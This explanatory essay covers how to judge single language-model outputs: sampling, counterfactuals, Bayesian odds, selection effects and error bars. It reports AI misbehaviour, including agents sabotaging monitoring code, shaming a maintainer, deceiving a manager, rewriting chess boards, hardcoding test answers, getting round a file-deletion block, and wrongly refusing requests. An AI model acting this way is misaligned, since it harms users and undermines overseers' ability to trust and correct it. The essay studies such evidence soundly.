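# Explaining surprising language model behaviour from individual outputs

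## How an output is produced, and what would count as explaining it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on these models, which sometimes behave in ways nobody expected. For example, a model may refuse a harmless request, cite a book that does not exist, or threaten in a safety test to expose somebody's affair. People who see such a case mostly read the output and infer from it why the model behaved that way. Researchers also have slower methods, such as running the model many times, changing the prompt, counting behaviours over thousands of outputs, or reading the numbers inside the model. What each of these methods can establish depends on how a model produces text and on what people want to know when they ask why.

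### From a prompt to one output

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the user's message, the developer's instructions, and any earlier conversation or documents. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then does a long chain of arithmetic on the tokens, which involves two sets of numbers called parameters and activations. Parameters are the model's permanent settings, and there are billions or even trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that they start out random. The model predicts the next word in many snippets of existing text, and after each prediction a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular text, so they differ from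 prompt to prompt while the parameters stay the same.

The arithmetic ends in a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy version with four candidates, in which a customer-support agent can look up an order (score 2.5), escalate the case to a human (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives about 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating, 14% for asking and 2% for denying.

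The software then chooses one token by sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that interval, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. A draw of 0.5 falls in the first stretch, so the agent looks up the order, whereas a draw of 0.7 falls in the next and makes it escalate. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. This repeats until the output, meaning everything the model produces in one run, is complete.

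So identical prompts can give different outputs, and an early difference tends to grow because every later token depends on the ones before it. The difference can become especially large in an agent (a model that can also take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email). For example, Hydari and Iqbal's support agent either opens an order record or hands the customer to a manager, and each run then continues from different information.

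Temperature controls how much the dice matter. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before it computes the probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(score i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score j / T)

A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high one shrinks them. With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
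|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

At temperature zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the software takes the most likely token every time. On ordinary servers, the output can still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a large open model was asked to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The cause was rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the last digits of the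 result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one ranks first. After the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Researchers can also replay a run without removing the randomness. Computers generate random numbers using a formula with a starting value, called the seed, and Hydari and Iqbal show that the same seed, model, prompt and numerical conditions reproduce the same text token for token. This is useful for debugging, but reproducing a surprising output doesn't explain why the model produced it.

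### Transcripts and behaviour rates

When an output is longer than a single reply, people read a transcript. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a transcript in its January 2026 guidance on evaluating agents as the complete record of a trial, including reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. The guidance distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the trial. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

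Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like a record of deliberation and may be one, but the model samples it token by token, like the rest of its output. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a reasoning model defines a distribution of possible chains of thought for a prompt, and that any one transcript is a single sample from it.

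In one experiment, researchers asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, and ran each version of the prompt 100 times. On eight prompts the answer varied from run to run, with "yes" in 46.3% of runs on average. Someone who ran one of those prompts once would have seen only a yes or a no, preceded by a page of reasoning. The 46.3% is an average of behaviour rates. A behaviour rate is the share of runs on a given prompt in which a defined behaviour occurs, and estimating one takes many runs. People who write prompts for a living learned early that they needed many runs. A participant interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rare behaviours.

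### Four questions in one

In an invented example, a customer tells a shop's chat assistant that her parcel is three weeks late, that she has asked about it twice already, and that her brother, a lawyer, finds the delay absurd. The assistant replies that it cannot discuss legal matters and ends the conversation. The developer runs the same message 100 times, gets this refusal 30 times, and wants to know why the assistant refused.

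Suppose refusals fall to 2 in 100 when the developer deletes the words "a lawyer" from the prompt. Then the mention of a lawyer explains the refusals in terms of the prompt. Suppose also that the chain of thought in the refusing runs contains the sentence "This may be a legal dispute". The developer restarts the model just before that sentence and keeps only the runs where it writes something with a different meaning. If the assistant nearly always tracks the parcel in those runs, then that reasoning step also explains the refusals.

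A researcher with access to the model's internals might find a pattern of activations that is strong on texts about lawsuits, suppress it, and see the refusals stop. The company that built the assistant might remember adding a few hundred training examples in which the right reply to a request for legal advice was a polite refusal, and find that a copy of the model trained without them never refuses this customer. Both findings also explain the refusals, the first by the model's internal workings and the second by its training history.

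All four answers are correct, and each describes a different point on the same causal path. Training set the parameters. The parameters and the prompt produced the activations, which set the probabilities. The tokens drawn from those probabilities became reasoning text that shaped whatever followed. Explanations conflict when they give different answers to the same question, such as when one person blames the word "lawyer" and another blames the customer's repeated complaints.

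Research on attribution, which tries to assign credit for an output, has split along similar lines. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates methods that score parts of the input, training examples, and components of the model. That scheme leaves out reasoning steps, but Macar and colleagues' work on individual sentences of a chain of thought covers them. People who ask why a model produced an output seldom say which kind of explanation they want, and the useful kind depends on what they can change. The shop, for example, can quickly reword its instructions but probably can't retrain the model.

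### One event and a rate

Suppose we compare two of the developer's hundred runs, one in which the assistant refused and one in which it tracked the parcel. They have the same prompt, parameters and training history, so none of these can explain why the runs differ. Their chains of thought do differ, and it is fair to say that the first run ended in a refusal because its chain of thought included the sentence about a legal dispute. But that sentence appeared in the first run and not the second because of the random draw.

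The lawyer fully explains why the assistant refuses 30% of the time when 2% is normal for such messages. The lawyer only partly explains why the assistant refused this customer this morning, because chance also played a part. How large a part chance plays depends on the rate. If a behaviour occurs in 99 runs out of 100, chance hardly matters. If it occurs in one run out of 1,000, there may still be something interesting to learn about why it happens at all, but someone who searches the one strange transcript for the trigger may be looking for something that the other 999 transcripts also contain.

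### Testing an explanation by prediction

The most practical way to tell good explanations from bad ones is to test their predictions. An explanation is a claim about what caused a behaviour, so anyone who holds it should be able to say when the behaviour would change. "It refuses when customers bring up lawyers" and "it refuses customers who keep complaining" both fit the shop's transcript, but they lead to different predictions for some edited versions of the message. Under the first explanation, the model should also refuse a first-time customer who mentions a solicitor; under the second, it should not.

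*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a measurement called counterfactual simulatability. In the paper's example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will now expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. In a real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon. Asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it said no.

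A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model writes up to ten related questions that the explanation seems to bear on. People use the explanation to predict the first model's answer to each, skipping any it doesn't settle, and then the first model answers the questions. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so it is higher when the explanation covers more varied cases. An explanation can easily score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, "it refuses messages containing the exact word lawyer" might always predict correctly but cover too few cases to be of much use.

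The explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave of their own answers to yes/no questions had a precision of roughly 77% to 84%, where guessing gets about half right. Precision here measures how often an explanation leads a reader to the right prediction. Both models are long out of date, and these figures matter less now than the finding that an explanation's precision was almost unrelated to how plausible it seemed. Chen and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of each explanation, based on its facts and logic. The raters agreed with one another reasonably well (0.39), but the correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01.

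The test has some weaknesses. The score depends on which edited questions someone chooses to ask, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A reader may also predict well without the explanation, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design to check whether seeing the explanation improves people's predictions. Open-ended writing is harder to test than yes-or-no answers because many different texts would fit the same explanation, a problem that *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses. When sampling makes a behaviour appear in some runs and not others, the reader should predict how often it occurs. For the shop, where the model still refuses in two runs out of a hundred, "Without the lawyer it will rarely refuse" is about right, while "Without the lawyer it won't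 refuse" is too strong.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Evidence for a causal claim is usually graded on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the ladder's three rungs as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is noticing that a symptom accompanies a disease. Doing is taking an aspirin to find out whether a headache stops. Imagining is asking, once the headache has gone, whether it would have gone without the aspirin.

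*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, using refusals as its running example. On the lowest rung, researchers find that the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. On the middle rung, researchers overwrite those activations and find that refusals become more or less frequent. This shows that intervening there changes refusals under the conditions they tested, though other parts of the model might serve the same function. On the top rung, researchers take a single case in which a user tricked the model into a harmful answer, and ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse that prompt.

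Under Joshi and colleagues' rule, evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Researchers often break this rule. The team compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, with language models doing most of the annotation under human oversight. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods could support.

The rule also holds for prompts. If the shop's developer searches old logs and finds that refusals cluster in messages that mention lawyers, that is seeing. Customers who mention lawyers may also be angrier and write longer messages, and either of those could be causing the refusals. Deleting the two words that mention the lawyer and running the message another hundred times is doing. It separates the effect of mentioning a lawyer from the effect of anger, because everything else in the message stays the same.

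Neither step fully answers the customer's own question, which is whether the assistant would have helped *her* if she had not mentioned her brother. Rerunning the edited message uses new random draws. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) describe a way to keep the draws fixed. Sampling a token is mathematically equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Given an output, they work out which random numbers could have produced it, then change the model and run it with those same numbers.

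If the support agent's random numbers were 0.1 for looking up the order and 1.9 for escalating, adding them to the scores gives totals of 2.6 and 3.25, so the agent escalates. An edit that lowers the escalation score by 1 would have reduced its total to 2.25, and the agent would not have escalated in this run. If the random number for escalating had been 3.2, the agent would have escalated with or without the edit.

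Different sampling mechanisms can give identical probabilities, before and after every possible edit, and still lead to different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. Ravfogel and colleagues discuss this problem, and chose their mechanism partly on precedent. So the customer's question has a definite answer only once someone has chosen a sampling mechanism.

Rates still put limits on that answer. If editing out the lawyer cuts refusals from 30 runs in 100 to 2, then at most 2 runs in 100 can refuse either way, whatever the mechanism. At least 28 of every 30 refusals therefore depended on the lawyer, and the customer can be fairly confident that hers did. If the edit cut refusals only to 20 in 100, the share that depended on the lawyer could be anywhere from a third to all of them, and more runs would not narrow that range.

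## What one output can and cannot establish

A single output shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens. Estimating a rate takes many runs, and most people who come across a strange output have only that output, often as a screenshot. If a shop's AI assistant refuses one customer, the chance of a refusal on that prompt was above zero, and anyone who said the assistant never refuses was wrong.

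### Existence proofs

A single example is enough to show that things of its kind exist, which mathematicians call an existence proof. In AI research, such proofs matter most when people doubt that a behaviour happens at all. For example, researchers had seen models deceive and sabotage in laboratory tests, but critics objected that the tests were contrived. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, therefore looked for cases among ordinary users, in transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge of a system don't share) or of related behaviour, such as disobeying an explicit instruction. They treat the clearest cases as "real-world proofs of existence".

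In the incident that scored highest on their scale, an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post that shamed the volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, and accused him of gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. One such case is enough to show that agents can behave this way outside laboratories.

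A single output is good evidence that a behaviour can occur only if the record of it is reliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to conversations on a chatbot company's own site impossible to doctor, but people can fake screenshots. One screenshot in their collection appears to show Claude trying to get disguised text past a second model that summarises Claude's reasoning for users. They could not verify it, so it is much weaker evidence than the matplotlib case, which Shambaugh documented himself.

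People also tend to credit the model with more than it did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, described it trying to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and posing as a blind person. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what other hints it received. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce the lie with that much help, but not that it would have thought of the plan on its own.

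An existence proof doesn't show how often something happens. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put a model in charge of a stock portfolio, gave it an insider tip and put it under pressure from its manager. They found that it sometimes hid the reason for its trade from the manager. They wrote that they had a single example and were drawing no conclusions about how likely this was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues observe that caveats like this don't stop other people from citing a result as firmer evidence than it is.

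### Presence and absence

An output that displays an ability is much stronger evidence about what a model can do than an output that displays a failure. The writer Gwern (2020) put this as a rule for users of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern had found that the vast majority of GPT-3's apparent failures went away with a different prompt and different settings, and blamed those failures on the user.

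A single correct output is strong evidence of an ability when the right answer is hard to guess. Suppose a model that can multiply two six-digit numbers without a calculator gets the right answer in 60% of runs. A model without this ability would have to guess a number of eleven or twelve digits, so one right answer nearly proves the ability. One wrong answer is much weaker evidence against it, because a model with the ability fails in 40% of runs and a model without it fails practically always, which makes a failure only 2.5 times as likely without the ability. On a yes-or-no question, even a right answer is weak evidence, because a guess is right half the time.

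Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single one. The able model would get all ten answers wrong in only about one of every 10,000 sets of ten. But these failures count against the ability only on that prompt. A different wording might bring it out, and there is always another wording to try, so it is hard to establish that a model lacks an ability.

At temperature zero, repeated failures may be no stronger evidence than a single failure that a model can't do a task. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of how people were testing the model, describes prompts that GPT-3 always answered wrongly at temperature zero, but would have answered correctly nearly every time if the tester had sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest overall probability.

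An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the most likely first token is "The", at 55%, and it is followed by one of many wrong answers, each with at most a 20% chance. The other 45% goes to the correct number, after which the answer ends. At temperature zero the software picks "The" every time and always gives a wrong answer. In twenty samples at temperature 1, the correct answer almost certainly appears at least once, and its overall probability is 45%, compared with at most 11% for any wrong answer.

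The same asymmetry applies to unwanted behaviour. A safety team that runs one scenario 100 times and never sees blackmail has learned that blackmail is rare in that scenario, but it has learned much less about scenarios it didn't try.

### Rival explanations

The multiplication example compared how probable one output was under two hypotheses. The same comparison works for explanations, and Bayes' rule gives its exact form:

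posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × (probability of the output if A is true / probability of the output if B is true)

The prior odds are how much likelier A seemed than B before anyone saw the output, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. An output that fits explanation A perfectly is still no evidence for A over B if it fits B just as well.

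In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe a case in which an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. Models often do strange things, so the agent may have been confused or made a mistake, even though the bug looks like clear evidence of scheming. The company needs to know which explanation is right, because the fix for a scheming model is very different from the fix for a confused one.

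Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company initially thinks there is a 1% chance its agent is scheming and a 99% chance it is honest but fallible. A particular kind of bug would appear in half of the transcripts where a scheming agent works on the monitoring code, but in only 1 in 100 of those where an honest agent does. The company opens one of these transcripts at random and finds the bug. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so the odds of scheming rise from 1 to 99 to 50 to 99, or about a 34% chance.

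The bug is strong evidence, but an ordinary error is still about twice as likely. The answer depends heavily on the prior, so two people can agree on everything in a transcript and still disagree about the model. If the company had started at 10%, the same transcript would have raised its estimate to 85%. If it had started at 0.1%, the estimate would have risen to about 5%.

The other inputs are just as open to dispute. A scheming agent that wanted to avoid detection might sabotage only one transcript in 100, as often as the honest agent makes a mistake. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the company would learn nothing about scheming from finding the bug.

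"Error" also covers several explanations. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several processes that could produce the same suspicious behaviour, including a reasonable attempt to follow ambiguous instructions, role-play, a trained habit of finishing the task at all costs, and a genuine internal goal. The true explanation may not be on the list, and Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the explanations that somebody has listed. Singh and colleagues traced a case of deception by the model DeepSeek R1 to its tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which they had constructed for the experiment. Few people would have thought of that from reading the deceptive output.

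### The worst of a thousand

The 34% figure is based on the company opening one transcript at random. If an employee instead searched 1,000 transcripts and reported the worst one, the company knows that at least one of the 1,000 contained such a bug, and the relevant probabilities are those of that event.

If each transcript has a chance p of containing the bug, the chance that at least one of N transcripts does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this is 99.996%. So the honest agent would almost certainly have produced a transcript like this too. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and the chance of scheming goes back to about 1%, where it started. The effect sets in well before 1,000:

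| Transcripts searched | Chance of at least one bug if scheming | Chance of at least one bug if error | Likelihood ratio | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 34% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10.4 | 9.5% |
| 100 | about 100% | 63.4% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 99.996% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

The transcript contains the same code and reasoning in every row, but the company should draw quite different conclusions from it depending on how the company received it. The number of bugs found in the search would have shown whether the agent was scheming, since a scheming agent would have left about 500 and an honest one about 10, but the employee left that number out by passing on only one transcript.

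Most famous outputs were selected from many others, and usually nobody knows how many. People post a conversation because it surprised them, and others repost it for the same reason. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* notes that people like to share good samples and that critics like to share bad ones even more. Either collection can be genuine and still be weak evidence of what the model usually does.

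Shaffer Shane and colleagues recorded how they searched. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, cut these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post out of nine, and 895 scored at least five. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents, roughly one for every 4,900 posts. The posts came from a far larger pool of conversations, most of which nobody posted. Slips that happen once in a million conversations will turn up repeatedly in a search this large.

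As a precaution, they required a scheming-related reading to be more plausible than a mundane one for a score of five, and instructed the scorer to assume a mundane error when in doubt. They also tested the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the experts also judged one post at a time. A long search through errors would find some posts in which an error looks unlikely, and judging each post on its own doesn't correct for that. Besides, 516 of the 698 incidents scored only five, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or doubts about credibility.

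This weakens the collection as evidence about why the models behaved as they did, but much less as evidence that such behaviour can occur, because a behaviour that turned up after three million posts still happened.

### Distinctive details

The best argument for reading a transcript closely is that it contains far more than the fact that there is a bug in it. Suppose a programming task comes with three tests, whose expected answers are 4,817, 902 and 77,316. The model's program passes all three, but it does no calculation. It recognises the three test inputs and returns those three numbers. A model that had misunderstood the problem might write almost any wrong program, but it would have practically no chance of writing this one. The reader can be sure from this one output that the model wrote the code to fit the tests.

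A detail can remain good evidence of scheming even in a transcript selected as the worst of many. Suppose the detail would appear in one transcript in 100 if the agent were scheming, and in one in a million if it were making errors. The worst of 1,000 transcripts would almost certainly contain the detail if the agent were scheming, and would have about a 0.1% chance of containing it if the agent were making errors. The likelihood ratio is about 1,000, which raises a 1% prior probability of scheming to 91%. As a rough rule, a detail remains good evidence if we would expect an innocent model to produce it much less than once in a search of that length.

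A shocking result doesn't necessarily help us tell one explanation of a model's behaviour from another. In one incident described by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear the cache, and it ran a delete command on the root of the user's D: drive, wiping out years of photographs and client work. The damage was awful, but a wrong file path is the kind of thing we would expect from an error. In another incident, an AI system recognised that it was blocked from deleting files, then deleted them by a method the block didn't cover. That is much harder to do by accident, whatever the files were worth. But a model that mistook the block for a technical fault might have done the same.

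Research can blur this distinction too. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues had models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and looked for attempts to hack the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 was hacking, since bad play can't explain rewriting the board. But the definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though weak players often make unexpected moves.

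Even a very distinctive detail has two limits as evidence. First, it may rule out an accident but still fit several motives. The model that copied out the test answers may have learned in training that passing tests earns a reward, taken "make the tests pass" literally, or left a placeholder that it meant to replace. Telling these apart usually takes experiments with the prompt, which a later section describes. Second, usually nobody has measured how often innocent models produce the detail. "One in a million" is the reader's estimate, and the only check on it is experiments on how well people and models read transcripts, also covered later.

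### The ape-language critique

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that research on AI scheming has relied too much on estimates of this kind. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. In the most famous anecdote from those projects, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a name for an animal she had no sign for.

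Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, gave another reading of Washoe's signs. A trainer had asked her "what that?", a question she had often answered in front of birds and bodies of water, so she may have named the water and then the bird. To decide between the readings, we would need to know whether she regularly put describing words before nouns. Her trainers had mostly not recorded the order of her signs, and counted "more tickle" and "tickle more" as the same thing, so the evidence needed to interpret the anecdote is missing.

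The teachers of Terrace's chimpanzee, Nim, logged more than 19,000 combinations of signs. Nim put "more" first in 974 two-sign combinations and second in only 124, which looked like the beginnings of grammar. Then the team transcribed three and a half hours of videotape. About 87% of Nim's utterances directly followed a teacher's signing, and 39% of those only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. Among children at a comparable stage, such repetitions made up about 18% of utterances.

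One set of photographs showed Nim signing "me hug cat". When the team looked again, they saw that his teacher was signing "you" during his "me" and "who?" during his "cat". None of the teachers had noticed this, and neither had the many fluent signers who watched Nim. Terrace later went further, concluding in *Why Chimpanzees Can’t Learn Language* that chimpanzees can't even learn words.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that striking examples need figures beside them showing how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. Gupta and colleagues extend this by separating behavioural claims about what a model does and how often, functional claims about the harm that results, and causal claims about why it happens. They argue that papers often describe behavioural evidence in words like "deception", which readers take as a claim about causes. They also prefer the full spread of results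 to selected examples, especially for rare behaviours. On this view, a single transcript is a small piece of behavioural evidence and should be used to support only a behavioural claim.

The history of Nim supports this only in part. The large, systematic count of 19,000 logged utterances led to the wrong conclusion, and a detailed look at a few hours of complete record corrected it. Terrace and colleagues warned that even an objectively assembled collection isn't enough without a permanent record of the signing and its context. This is a reason to read whole transcripts as well as count.

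Another reply to the critique is that anecdotes are good enough for people who worry about the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but they want to know whether the behaviour recurs. They compare it to a tennis player calling a good serve out, where one call can't show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. This is right if the ball clipped the line, but if it landed a metre inside, one call is quite informative. And if the claim under test is that a player *never* makes a wrong call, one wrong call disproves it, whatever the reason. Developers do make claims of that sort about their models, and safety testers need only one failure to disprove them.

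Another reply is that waiting for rigorous evidence may be a mistake if the danger is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence once delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but that nobody should describe it as strong.

In the case of the monitoring bug, suppose that an investigation would reveal any scheming in time to prevent the damage. At a 34% chance of scheming, the investigation is worthwhile if the damage would cost more than about three times as much as the investigation. At 1%, the damage would have to cost more than 100 times as much, which is still plausible for an agent that can disable its own monitoring. So the company might well investigate in both cases, but it would be wrong in either case to announce that it had caught its model scheming.

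AI researchers also have an advantage over people who study apes. Nobody could show Washoe that swan again for the first time. A language model given the same prompt starts fresh on every run, so anyone with the prompt and access to the model can find out whether a strange output was a fluke.

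## How random sampling affects comparisons between models

People often compare two models by giving each the same prompt and reading the replies. Suppose a shop is choosing between two models for its assistant. Given a customer's message about a late parcel, model A wrongly refuses to help in 10% of runs and model B in 30%. The shop doesn't know these rates, so it runs the message once on each model.

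Both models help in 63% of such trials (0.9 × 0.7) and both refuse in 3% (0.1 × 0.3), so the shop can't tell which is worse in 66% of trials. In 27% of trials only B refuses, and the shop correctly prefers A. In the other 7% only A refuses, and the shop picks the worse model. So when the two outputs differ, the shop picks the worse model about one time in five. A's refusal may also include a page of reasoning about legal risk, which would give the shop a convincing explanation for its wrong conclusion.

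With ten runs of each model, the shop ranks the models correctly 81% of the time, sees a tie 12% of the time, and still gets the order wrong 7% of the time. The extra runs mostly turn ties into correct rankings.

### How precise a measured rate is

The share of runs in which a behaviour appears is only an estimate of the true behaviour rate. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. For a true rate p and n independent runs, it is

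standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with 10 runs, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Researchers don't know the true rate, so they use the observed rate in the standard error formula. They usually report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of these intervals should contain the true rate.

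The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few runs, the interval can be badly wrong. If a model refuses in 2 runs out of 20, the interval runs from −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative rates. If it refuses in none of the 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 runs can't prove that the model never refuses.

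The rule of three works better in that case. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so seeing no cases in n runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. The safety team that ran one scenario 100 times and never saw blackmail therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3%, since a model with that rate would show no blackmail in about one in twenty such tests. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 runs without blackmail.

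Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 test results from models whose true success rates they had set, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per test. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. This matters because many tests of advanced abilities are small. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition used to compare models, has 15 problems.

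They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian method. The Wilson interval, from 1927, always stays between 0% and 100%. For 2 refusals in 20 runs, it gives about 3% to 30%. The Bayesian method starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then updates on the runs, and can also give the probability that one model's rate is higher than another's. If A refuses once in ten runs and B three times, the probability that B has the higher rate is about 84%. That may be enough to choose a supplier for a parcel assistant, but it is weak support for a published claim that B refuses more.

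### How many runs a comparison needs

When two models run independently, the standard error of the difference between their rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 60 runs each, A's standard error is 3.9 points and B's is 5.9, so the difference has a standard error of about 7.1 points. The true gap of 20 points is 2.8 times that standard error.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen 5% of the time if the models were the same. The observed gap varies around the true one, so when the true gap is 2.8 standard errors, the observed gap passes the threshold about 80% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is called the power of the experiment, and 80% is the usual target.

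Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns this reasoning into a formula for planning tests of language models. For one prompt and two models it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)²

where n is the number of runs of each model, 1.96 sets the 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 sets the 80% power. For rates of 10% and 30%, this is 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59 runs of each. Smaller gaps are far more expensive to detect:

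| True rates | Runs of each model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | about 17 |
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

An experiment with low power usually misses a real difference. With ten runs each, the shop would find a significant gap between A and B only about one time in five, so finding no significant gap would be weak evidence that A and B perform equally well. When the shop did find a significant gap, it would overestimate its size, because the true gap is 20 points and an observed gap must be at least about 34 points to count as significant at that sample size.

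Testing many behaviours makes it more likely that random sampling will produce a false difference between models. Comparing two identical models on 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

### Comparing models over many prompts

The shop cares about more than one message, and the models may differ on some messages and not on others. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. A model's score then varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. If a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times,

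variance of the average score = ( variance between questions + variance within questions / K ) / n

Asking each question more often reduces only the part of the variance (the square of the standard error) that comes from the model's own randomness. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

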